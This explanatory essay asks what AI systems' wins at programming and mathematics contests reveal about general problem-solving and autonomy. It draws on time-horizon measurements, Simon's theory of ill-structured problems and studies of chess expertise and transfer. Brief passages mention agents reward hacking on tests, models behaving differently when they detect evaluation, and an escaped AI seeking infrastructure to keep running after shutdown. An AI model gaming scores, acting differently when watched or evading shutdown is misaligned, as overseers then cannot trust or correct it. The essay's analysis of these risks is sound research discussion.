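# What contest wins reveal about an AI's general problem-solving and autonomy

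## What a contest win is and what is inferred from it

A contest has fixed rules, a time limit and a score, and its entrants attempt problems that other people have set. Artificial-intelligence (AI) systems now win many contests designed for humans in mathematics, programming, forecasting and hacking. In July 2026, a system from OpenAI won the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a yearly programming championship in Japan. It scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

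AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, for a maximum of 8,300. The system solved all five and the runner-up solved three. That is a wide margin, but it doesn't mean the system is "twice as good". Because the system got the maximum score, the result also doesn't show how much harder the problems could have been and still been solved.

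### The chain of inference

Few people care about those five problems for their own sake. They care about what the win implies, and the reasoning from it usually passes through some or all of these claims:

1. The system solves these problems.
2. It solves problems of this kind.
3. It solves problems in general.
4. It can do real work alone.
5. It could do serious harm alone.

Spectators saw only the first of these, and commentators differ in how far down the list they go. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) judged that people had probably had their last realistic chance of beating the top models at competitive programming, but added that human programmers were not obsolete, "at least not yet". Others go further, based on other test results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers and businesspeople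 share a chart of AI progress on software tasks, made by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The paper behind the chart, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), connects the ability to finish long tasks with dangers such as AI that develops weapons of mass destruction, or that copies itself and adapts outside human control. It also notes that many leading developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide which safeguards a system needs, so a bad inference can lead to too few precautions or too many.

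Each step down the list needs its own evidence. To infer that a system that solved these problems can solve others of the same kind, one needs to test it on new problems that it cannot have seen in training, preferably more than one set. Contests are a fairly good source of these.

It is harder to infer skill at problems in general from skill at programming puzzles. A contest problem is what the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called well structured, which roughly means that the starting point, the permitted moves and the test of success are given at the outset. In an ill-structured problem some of these are missing, and the solver must work them out along the way. Skill at one sort of problem may or may not come with skill at another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because the systems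 could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Particular weaknesses like these, reported in February 2026, can disappear within months, but the unevenness is more lasting.

Real work involves colleagues, half-remembered decisions and clients who aren't sure what they want. Causing serious harm may also involve an opponent who is trying to prevent it. The concern here is usually called dangerous autonomous capability, which is the ability to carry out seriously harmful activity, such as breaking into a computer network, with little or no human help.

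Uncertainty also accumulates across the four steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only about 41%. The last claim could still be true if the chain fails, so this does not make it 59% likely to be false. A system might well be able to break into a network, but the best evidence would then come from watching it try, and the programming contest win would add little.

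Evidence exists on the separate steps. Theorists have studied what gives a problem its structure, and psychologists have studied whether human experts carry their skill from one field into another. The record of game-playing programs covers nearly thirty years, while the contest record of general-purpose models is much shorter. Statisticians have examined whether scores on different tests rise together. There are also controlled comparisons of automatic scoring with expert judgement, observations of AI at work inside companies, and hacking contests that can be compared with real intrusions.

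### What it is that wins

Most recent winners are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge quantity of text to produce text, including computer code and mathematical argument. Developers usually train the model further. One common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model problems whose answers a program can check and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Contest problems suit this method well. In a January 2026 note, one of the main developers of METR's testing method concludes that any task a machine can grade can also be used for training, so it is hard to build a gradable test that does not overestimate real-world performance (METR, 2026).

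A model on its own only turns input into output. The harness, which many researchers call a "scaffold", is the software around the model that lets it use tools, retry and run many attempts. With a harness, a model can work as an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight.

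A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. When METR moved its tests from one software framework to another, it ran five models on the same tasks in both, and two of them did significantly better in the old framework. Those differences were modest, but they can be much larger when the harness also controls test-time computation, the computing a system does while working on a problem rather than during training. The system may write out longer reasoning, or produce many candidate solutions, test them and improve the promising ones. According to an OpenAI researcher cited by The Decoder, the company's entry at AtCoder was a model with a small harness for scaling up test-time computation.

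*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes training models from the Nemotron family for programming contests on 22,000 selected problems, then adding a loop that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines solutions. On the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, the smaller model scored 130 points before this training, 291 after it, and 468 with the loop. The threshold for gold was 438.3. The loop added 177 points, slightly more than the 161 from training, and without it the model would have fallen well short of gold.

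A larger system that the developers built for the contest then attempted the 2026 olympiad's problems while the event was running, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. This is strong evidence that the system could handle new problems of a familiar kind, but weak evidence of general ability, because the developers had prepared it for this contest. OpenAI has stressed that it did not train its contest systems specifically for each competition. If so, its wins are stronger evidence of general ability, though they still concern problems with checkable answers.

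A medal table also doesn't show what the system cost to run. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, reports that its agent spent $1,300 on computing when it beat 804 people in an AtCoder optimisation contest, a low cost for a first place.

### Time horizons

Contest scores are hard to compare with ordinary work, so researchers often use another measure. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each. It then fits a curve for each agent,

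$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t)),$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, because $p$ is one half when $t$ equals $h$.

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. Using a larger set of tasks, METR later estimated 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were improving rapidly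 and becoming harder to measure.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons are also much shorter when the required success rate is higher. The 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

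The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons with a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

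The kind of task matters even more than the length. METR's January 2026 note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Every horizon is measured on a particular collection of tasks, and METR chose tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scorable. In those respects, they are more like contest problems than like most jobs.

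### Four senses of autonomy

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and METR also warns against reading it as the length of time an AI can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The two are easy to confuse because "autonomy", or working without human direction, covers at least four abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

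The plainest ability inferred from a contest win is running unattended. Contests do test this, and OpenAI's entry in AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final worked for ten hours with no human help. But a contest's length can mislead. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. By the same reasoning, the seven-hour algorithm final of 2026 was five shorter tasks. It did not require anyone to keep a single piece of work coherent for seven hours, unlike a long debugging job in which each repair uncovers the next fault.

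Contests test recovery from errors, but under forgiving conditions. Two hours into the final, OpenAI's system had failed several times on the two hardest problems, and it went on to solve both. AtCoder judges solutions during the contest, so every entrant can learn that a solution is wrong and try the same problem again. Each wrong attempt adds five minutes to a penalty that is used only to rank entrants with equal points. By contrast, a mistaken command on a company's live database can do damage that a second attempt won't undo.

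The source of the correction matters. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the place of human judgement in autonomous systems, cites experiments in which models changed some correct answers to wrong ones when researchers merely prompted them to reconsider. Agents have still improved at correcting their mistakes. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 but only 2 of 32 by the later o1 model. The agents still struggled in environments that gave no clear feedback.

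Contests reveal little about how well an AI chooses goals, because the organisers have already chosen the goal and the entrant decides only which problem to attack next and when to give up on it. Designing a new test for AI involves more of this choice, since much of the work is deciding what is worth measuring. METR set models this task in 2026, and its staff found none of the resulting designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is more evidence about goal-setting than an olympiad medal could provide, but it is still thin, because it comes from one organisation's staff judging one kind of task.

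The last ability is obtaining resources: computing power, money, accounts, and access to other people's machines. Contests don't test it, because the developer provides and pays for the computers. This is a serious omission for questions about danger. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public traces might reveal an AI that has escaped human control, assumes but does not show that such an agent would need observable infrastructure to operate. An agent already running on its owner's servers could do some damage without acquiring anything, but to keep going after the owner tried to shut it down, it would probably have to find somewhere else to run.

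### Capability and propensity

Everything so far concerns capability, which is what a system can do. Propensity is what it tends to do. A locksmith can open most front doors on the street but leaves them shut, and a lock-picking test would not reveal that choice.

Solving a contest problem proves that the system could solve it with that harness and that much computing. Failing is weaker evidence about capability, because the system might have succeeded with a better harness or more attempts. Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation". A contest provides very little evidence about propensity, because the entrant has one task, which everyone wants done, and little occasion to do anything else.

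Tests of capability sometimes reveal propensities too. METR has to check its agents' runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets the score without doing the task as intended, and human reviewers examine the suspicious cases. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore better evidence of a model's propensities than good behaviour is.

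An AI system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, matter more when no human intends the harm. A criminal can use a system that has no tendency to cause harm on its own, as long as it complies, so the main question in that case is what the system can do. If no human intends the harm, it is also necessary to explain why the system would cause it.

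## Theory: what makes a problem well structured or ill structured

Contest problems differ from most jobs, but it is hard to say exactly how, or whether the difference would matter to a solver that was good enough at contests. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) asked whether the AI methods that had worked on puzzles and logic could also handle messier work, such as designing a building. He concluded that they could, and much of the paper argues that the two kinds of problem are less distinct than they seem.

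### Simon's six conditions

Simon thought a formal definition was impossible, so he listed requirements that people had proposed at one time or another. A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets them:

1. A definite test exists for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it. A program can check a completed sudoku, but there is no agreed test for a good wedding speech.
2. The solver can describe the starting point, the goal and every state in between in a fixed set of terms, which Simon calls a problem space. Every state of a Rubik's Cube, for instance, is an arrangement of coloured squares.
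3. The description also covers the legal moves, along with any illegal ones the solver might want to think about. In a river-crossing puzzle the boat may hold only three people, but the solver can still imagine a crossing with four.
4. The solver can express anything it might learn about the problem in such terms. In noughts and crosses, there is little to learn beyond facts about marks on nine squares.
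5. If the solver acts on the outside world, its description predicts the effect of each action with complete accuracy. A program that stacks simulated blocks can meet this condition. A robot that stacks real ones can't, because real blocks slip.
6. All of this holds in practice, with a feasible amount of computing and searching. In principle a chess player could find the best move by following every line of play to its end, but nobody has the time.

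What counts as feasible depends on the solver's computing power and, Simon adds, its patience. A problem can therefore become better structured without changing. Reed (2015), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, recounts that in 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced a checkers program that would never lose. The proof took hundreds of computers nearly two decades, because the game has about 500 billion billion positions. Finding a safe move, which had been a matter of judgement, became a matter of calculation.

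Well-structured problems can still be difficult, as *Complex Cognition* (2026) notes in a discussion of data-analysis software. An olympiad problem may be too hard for almost everyone who tries it. Running a household meets hardly any of Simon's conditions, yet millions of people manage it.

### Theorem proving, chess and a house

Proving a theorem in formal logic can be an ill-structured problem on a strict reading, although it looks like an extreme case of a well-structured one. A mechanical proof checker provides the test, the rules of inference provide the legal moves, and nothing in the outside world can cause surprises. But someone looking for a proof may also reason about the logical system from outside it, build a model of it, or borrow the plan of another proof that seems similar. If the solver can bring in such resources partway through, the relevant knowledge was not all specified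 in advance, and Simon saw this as the difficulty. Programs could already do some of these things in 1973. Simon argued that ingenuity, whatever it is, generally takes the solver outside the original problem space.

A chess position has a best move in principle, but a program has to settle for the move that scores highest on an approximate measure of how good a position is. The measure may be wrong, and the opponent may reply with something the program didn't foresee. Simon therefore called chess well structured "in the small", when a player is considering one move, and ill structured "in the large", over a whole game. A move on a real board can't be taken back, and after each reply the player has to work out what the problem now is.

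Designing a house without a standard plan initially meets few of the conditions for a well structured problem. Nobody can say at the outset what would count as a good enough house. The materials could be anything from wood to ice or camel hide, and the architect could begin with the floor plan, the facade or a list of what the family needs. Even a careful model predicts the finished building imperfectly. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which Simon doubted Wright had intended.

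Simon described how architects nevertheless finish houses. They divide the house into a floor plan and a structure, then divide the structure into supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and continue until they reach fairly ordinary engineering problems, such as choosing a heating system that must keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside. They draw further requirements from memory, handbooks or specialists as these become relevant. Simon proposed a program with two parts that would take turns. A problem solver would work on the current well-structured piece, and a retrieval mechanism would use features of the current state to bring in new goals, constraints and options. A weakness of this method is that a later decision can undo an earlier one without the architect noticing.

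Large organisations seem to work in much the same way. Simon quotes an account from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship. Senior officers set the speed, armour and range in general terms, and some fourteen departments then worked on the guns, engines, wireless and other parts. Each department had a fairly clear task, but the process as a whole met none of the six conditions.

Simon concluded that problems are rarely well structured to begin with. He wrote that it is only a slight exaggeration to say that there are "only ISPs [ill-structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers". He saw no firm boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason to think that AI would need new kinds of process to solve ill-structured ones. The only difference might be how much knowledge could be relevant.

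### Wicked problems and negotiable rules

In the same year, Rittel and Webber, professors of design and city planning at Berkeley, came close to the opposite view. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called public policy problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science was developed to handle. Their examples include where to put a freeway and how to change a tax rate or a school curriculum. Such a problem has no definitive description, and in a society whose members want different things, there is no undisputed public good to judge a solution by. Each problem may also be a symptom of another. Street crime could come from moral decay, permissiveness or a lack of opportunity, and the explanation chosen strongly influences the remedy. Planners also can't experiment freely, because a city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then cheaply remove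 it.

Some of this fits on Simon's continuum, at the far end from sudoku, but the disagreement over goals fits less well. An architect can get closer to a house the client will like by learning more about the client. When a city plans a road, it has to decide whose neighbourhood the road will go through, and neither learning more about traffic nor retrieving more from memory will settle that.

Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, made a narrower argument that is harder to fit into Simon's account. The rules of a puzzle or game define the task, so someone who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess, whereas most of the constraints on a design are negotiable. An architect who persuades a client to renovate the old house instead of building a new one is still doing the job. The laws of nature aren't negotiable, but they leave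 most of a design open. Mistakes in design can also waste money or kill people, and designers have to imagine or model the consequences of a decision because they can't observe them straight away.

Goel looked for signs of these differences in how people think. Professional designers talked aloud for two to three hours while they worked on a self-service post office, a postal teller machine or a teaching package. Goel compared three of these records with two older ones of undergraduates solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. Explicit deduction produced 41% of the statements in the puzzle records and 1.3% in the design records. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and made about 7% of the possible connections between them, whereas one puzzle solver divided the sum into its six columns and made 20%. Designers also tried to change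 the problem to suit what they already knew, which the puzzle doesn't allow.

The comparison uses the records of five people, and the designers were experts while the puzzle solvers were students. Goel chose typical cases from each end of the range, so the results can't show whether there is a boundary in the middle. He also conceded that the two kinds of problem are difficult to tell apart at the level of individual states and operations, where researchers normally define a problem space. Simon could fairly have answered that this concession matched his own argument.

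Goel's best reply comes from Simon's own earlier work with the computer scientist Allen Newell. According to the design researcher Kees Dorst, their theory holds that the structure of a task determines the possible problem spaces, and that those spaces determine which programs can solve it. If so, a substantive difference between tasks should make some difference to how they are solved.

Goel (2014) went further in *Creative brains*, proposing that design needs two mechanisms. One works with vague, ambiguous material such as rough sketches and moves from one idea to another, while the other works with precise material and fills in the detail. Some evidence comes from an experiment by Goel and Grafman, cited in *What part of the brain is involved in graphic design thinking*, in which an architect with frontal-lobe lesions could not sketch out a preliminary design, although people without such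 damage could. This is suggestive, but it concerns one patient, and a machine might not need the same two mechanisms even if the human brain does.

In a review written four decades after Simon's paper, Reed sides with Simon but adds that the same strategies have different effects on different kinds of problem. He compares puzzles, insight problems, classroom exercises and design tasks, and finds that people represent problems, search for solutions and draw analogies in all of them. An insight usually solves a puzzle outright, but in design it tends to achieve only one step. Analogies help with puzzles but can make designs less original. People who saw examples of toys before inventing their own produced similar ones, even when told not to. Reed was not a neutral judge, since he had worked with Simon for six months in 1975 and calls it the highlight of his career, but he reports the differences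 openly. He leaves open whether wicked problems are harder than the design tasks he considered.

### Processes and tasks

Simon has the stronger argument about processes. His opponents showed that people divide their effort differently on design problems, but people could still be using the same basic operations in different proportions. Goel's claim that vague representations need a separate mechanism also looks weaker now than it did in 2014, because language models handle ambiguous text and precise code with the same mechanism. Simon remarked that the programs of his day lacked a very large memory of information that might become relevant, and training on a huge quantity of text gives language models something close to that.

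Goel has the stronger argument about tasks. Simon's examples combine two ways a problem can lack structure. Chess lacks it because the player can't calculate far enough ahead, although the rules and the definition of checkmate are fixed. A house design lacks it mainly because nobody has yet decided what the house should be like. Faster computers help a great deal with chess but very little with deciding what a client wants. The architect can ask the client questions, but part of the skill is knowing which ones to ask and when there are enough answers to start drawing.

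For judging contests, the difference between tasks matters more than the similarity of the processes. Replacing a problem with an easier one may be the most useful work an architect or consultant does on a project, if the client agrees, but contests have no way to reward it, and an entrant that does it has broken the rules or failed.

### Scoring contests and jobs

Simon's list leaves out three features that make contests easier. The entrant usually knows that a solution exists, so it doesn't have to wonder whether to give up. It also loses little by retrying, and the rules don't change partway through.

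The table below applies all nine features to four tasks. The olympiad is the International Olympiad in Informatics, whose 2025 *Contest Rules* say that every submission receives a score on each part of the problem. The optimisation contest is the ten-hour final described in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), in which entrants worked on a single problem. The entries are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them by one step.

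| Feature | Olympiad problem | Ten-hour optimisation contest | Maintaining a software project | Running a small business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite, mechanical test | Yes | Yes for "better", no for "best" | Partly: automatic tests miss some of what users need | No: profit is measurable, but it is rarely the only aim |
| States describable in fixed terms | Yes | Yes | Partly: the code is, but "finished" isn't | No |
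| Legal moves clear in advance | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No: new options keep appearing |
| All useful knowledge fits those terms | Partly: the key idea may come from elsewhere | Partly, for the same reason | No: colleagues may remember reasons nobody wrote down | No |
| Effects of actions predictable | Yes: no outside world | Yes: no outside world | Partly: users and other software cause surprises | No |
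| Feasible in practice | Yes | Partly: the best answer may be out of reach | Partly | No |
| Solution known to exist | Yes | A good one, though perhaps not the best | Often | No |
| Retries cheap | Yes | Yes | Before release, mostly | Rarely |
| Rules stay fixed | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The features overlap and some matter far more than others, so adding up the columns would be a mistake. Making a business's goal perfectly clear, for example, would not remove its competitors.

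People often describe optimisation contests as open-ended, and in one respect they are. The entrant can always look for a better answer and may never learn whether it has found the best. The setters may not know the best answer either. Sakana AI reports that its agent won an AtCoder optimisation contest with an algorithm that outperformed the setters' intended solution. According to Understanding AI, the organisers of the 2026 finals chose an optimisation problem designed to help the humans, but OpenAI's system, the runner-up in 2025, was the clear winner. These results are good evidence that AI systems can do well on problems with no known best answer.

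The 2025 final still had the rest of the structure. Entrants could resubmit without penalty after a five-minute wait, which allows about 120 attempts in ten hours. The final ranking used fresh inputs, which helped guard against overfitting to the visible ones, but the fresh inputs followed the same problem statement and scoring rule. On most rows of the table, the contest is much closer to the olympiad than to the software project.

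Software maintenance includes both well-structured and ill-structured problems. Some tasks look just like contest problems, such as making a slow function faster without changing its output. But a maintainer may also have to decide whether a complaint describes a bug or a feature, or whether to break one user's program to repair another's. Programming contests don't require either decision.

### The setter's share of the work

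Suppose a contest setter hears that a delivery firm's parcels are arriving late. The setter treats this as a routing problem, draws a map, assumes that the firm knows every order by morning, and defines the score as the total distance driven. The setter then tries a few versions and discards those that are trivial or hopeless. The entrants receive a well-structured problem, and the winner may find routes that no human dispatcher would have thought of. But the parcels may have been late because the drivers kept resigning, and nothing in the contest would have given the entrants a reason to ask about that.

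Whoever sets a contest has already structured the problem, so a win can't show whether the entrant could have done that itself. A system that excels at planning routes may also be capable of asking about the drivers.

Simon rejected the claim, sometimes made by critics of early AI, that structuring a problem is the only real problem solving. He and Newell had argued that if this were true, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem, since the solver could reuse its structure for the rest. Contest problems support his view, because they are still hard after the setter has structured them. But Simon granted that people put much of their effort into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them. If that holds for most professional work, contests test the smaller part of it.

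Entrants do some of the structuring themselves. A programmer may have to recognise that a story about islands and ferries is a question about networks, then divide the problem into parts and choose which to attempt first. Simon found this sort of restructuring in theorem proving, and a contest win is evidence of it, although the entrant never has to decide what would count as success.

Researchers can test part of the missing skill directly. Simon mentions a program he had recently built with the psychologist John Hayes that turned simple written instructions into input for a problem solver. Language models now do this on a larger scale. *Search Hardness-Aware LLM-Based Problem Formulation for Expensive Simulation-Driven Design* (2026) reviews systems that translate a problem in ordinary language into a formal optimisation model, including entries to a competition called NL4Opt. Most of the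 studies it reviews check whether the model is correct or runs, but not whether it makes the problem efficient to solve. These tests start one step earlier than a programming contest does, but whoever wrote the description has already decided what to optimise.

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared the written reasoning of 18 models with records of people thinking aloud. The models most often began building a solution before they had represented the problem, whereas models and people who reasoned successfully first identified the relevant features and constraints. The researchers then told models which steps to take in which order. For a dilemma, they told them to identify the values in conflict, list possible ways to resolve it, and follow each one to its consequences. With this guidance, the strongest models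 became more accurate on ill-structured problems, by 9.7 percentage points overall and 18.8 for the dilemmas, but weaker models became less accurate.

Simon would probably have liked this result, since the strongest models improved without any new mechanisms. But the improvement came from structure that the researchers supplied. Later models may need less of that help, and researchers can find out by giving them the problem before anyone has structured it.

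## Experiments and follow-up studies on human experts

Psychologists have closely studied some human contest winners, especially chess players. When a teenager wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad, most people assume that the winner would also do well at other difficult work. They could be right, either because practising for the contest improved the winner's thinking in general or because the winner was unusually able to begin with. There is little evidence that practice has such a broad effect, but fairly good evidence that winners are unusually able.

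### Memory for chess positions

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what makes chess masters better than ordinary players. He found no large difference in how far ahead they think, as *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) recounts. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, possibly fewer, but they considered better ones, while weaker players spent a lot of time on the consequences of bad moves. Later experiments partly corrected this. De Groot had used a fairly simple position, and stronger players do calculate further when a position demands deep calculation, according to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025).

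De Groot found a much clearer difference in memory. He showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces correctly, and players below that level did far worse.

Chase and Simon (who also wrote about ill-structured problems) repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. They used positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, and boards with the same pieces scattered at random. After five seconds with a real position, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the random boards the master did no better than the other two, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

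The master's score of 16 pieces was well below de Groot's figures. Chase and Simon suspected their choice of positions was the cause, since several came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained he couldn't get the sense of these. They tried nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles, and the master's score rose to 81%, against 49% for the club player and 33% for the beginner. He recognised four of the nine positions but recalled those hardly better than the others (83% against 79%), so he wasn't just remembering famous games.

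People can hold only a few items in mind at once. Chase and Simon reasoned that if a master has room for about five items and can still replace more than twenty pieces, each item must be a group of four or five pieces, which they called a "chunk". A castled king with a rook beside it and three pawns in front might be one chunk to a master but five separate pieces to a beginner. The players also tended to put pieces down in quick bursts, with pauses of two seconds or more between them, and Chase and Simon took each burst to be a chunk. A master has learned tens of thousands of chunks over years of play, and a familiar one often brings a good move to mind. The patterns are so specific that players remember a position less well when it is mirrored, although the pieces still attack and defend each other in the same way.

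Chess experts recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks said for two decades that experts had no advantage with random material. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and the strongest group had beaten the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had three players. Stronger players recalled roughly one extra piece for every 400 points on the chess rating scale, compared with about five when the positions were real. (A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.) Someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will occasionally find one on a random board by luck, and Gobet and Simon's computer simulation of chess memory produced the same effect.

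The random boards showed that the master's extraordinary memory was specific to chess. An observer who had seen only the real positions would have concluded that his memory was extraordinary in general.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying skills learned in one task to another. Transfer is near if the tasks are alike and far if they aren't. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that transfer depends on the elements two tasks share. They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that the improvement carried over only partly to other shapes and sizes. *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the theory with a pianist, who can use knowledge of music theory to understand a violin concerto but would need a great deal of training to play one.

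Near transfer can be surprisingly incomplete, even within a single game. Gobet and colleagues describe an experiment on chess masters and grandmasters who specialised in one of two openings, the standard sequences of moves that begin a game. The players tried to remember positions and find good moves, and did about one standard deviation worse when the position came from outside their own opening. A drop of that size would take an average performer down to about the 16th percentile.

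On the other hand, *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* (Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues, 2023) found that players of the video game StarCraft 2 coped well when the publisher changed the game. StarCraft 2 simulates a war between two economies, and a 2013 expansion added seven new kinds of unit, which opened up new tactics and weakened many old ones. Records of more than 80,000 matches by 107 players showed little loss of skill. However, Thompson and colleagues measured skill by how quickly a player acted after looking at a new part of the map, and that speed may survive a change of rules better than good strategy does.

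The most ambitious claims for chess concern far transfer, and many schools teach the game in the hope of improving children's mathematics or general reasoning. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training (exercises in holding and manipulating information in the mind). On later tests of thinking and schoolwork, trained groups outscored control groups by an average of 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory.

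Those averages are mildly encouraging, but they depend on what the control groups were doing. In many experiments the control groups carried on with their normal lessons, while the trained children also had the excitement of something new and a teacher who expected it to work. Better experiments use an active control group, which gets some other new activity. When Sala and Gobet separated the two designs, the benefit of music fell from 0.25 to 0.03 with active controls, and that of working-memory training from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 even against active controls, so the children had learned something, but it was near transfer.

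Sala and Gobet then ran the kind of chess experiment that had been missing, comparing Italian primary-school classes given 25 hours of chess lessons with classes given 25 hours of checkers and classes given neither (*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, 2017). On a six-question mathematics test, after adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess players averaged 1.64, the checkers players 1.75 and the others 1.83. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. They also cite a trial of nearly 4,000 children in England, which found that chess lessons had no effect on examination results a year later.

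These experiments are good evidence that a school chess club doesn't make children better at mathematics, but weaker evidence about champions. Twenty-five hours is very little beside the ten years or so that a master puts in, and nobody can randomly assign children to become grandmasters. Still, if difficult mental practice strengthened thinking in general, the better experiments should have shown some sign of it by now.

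### Ill-defined problems and feedback

Chess and school mathematics are both fairly well structured, so even strong transfer between them would not show whether skill carries over to problems with unclear goals. Schraw, Dunkle and Bendixen (1995) studied this more directly in *Cognitive processes in well-defined and ill-defined problem solving*. They defined well-defined problems as having a single, guaranteed solution, and ill-defined problems as having several possible solutions, none guaranteed. As they predicted, people's performance on one kind was independent of their performance on the other, and beliefs about knowledge, such as whether it is certain or open to revision, helped explain performance only on the ill-defined problems.

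This result is probably the most relevant human evidence on how well an olympiad medal predicts performance in a job with ill-defined problems, but it is hard to put much weight on it because noisy scores can hide a real correlation and answers to such problems are difficult to score consistently. Hong (1998), in *The Relationship Between Well-Structured And Ill-Structured Problem Solving In Multimedia Simulation*, found something closer to a partial overlap. Subject knowledge and the ability to justify an answer mattered for both kinds of science problem, but the ill-structured ones also drew on metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and non-cognitive factors. If that is right, a contest tests only some of what ill-structured problems require.

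Other research asks when experience makes an expert's intuition trustworthy. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long held opposing views on this. Klein admired the fireground commanders he studied, who often made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Kahneman had seen confident experts make predictions that were barely better than guesses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust if the environment contains stable regularities and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players and firefighters meet these conditions reasonably well, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not, however experienced they are. Experts' confidence doesn't show whether their intuitions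 are reliable, because people feel just as sure of an intuition they had no opportunity to learn.

Kahneman and Klein drew on the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing or misleading. (Rittel and Webber's wicked problems are a different idea, though many problems are wicked in both senses.) Hogarth's best example is an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease himself, and each correct prediction made him more confident.

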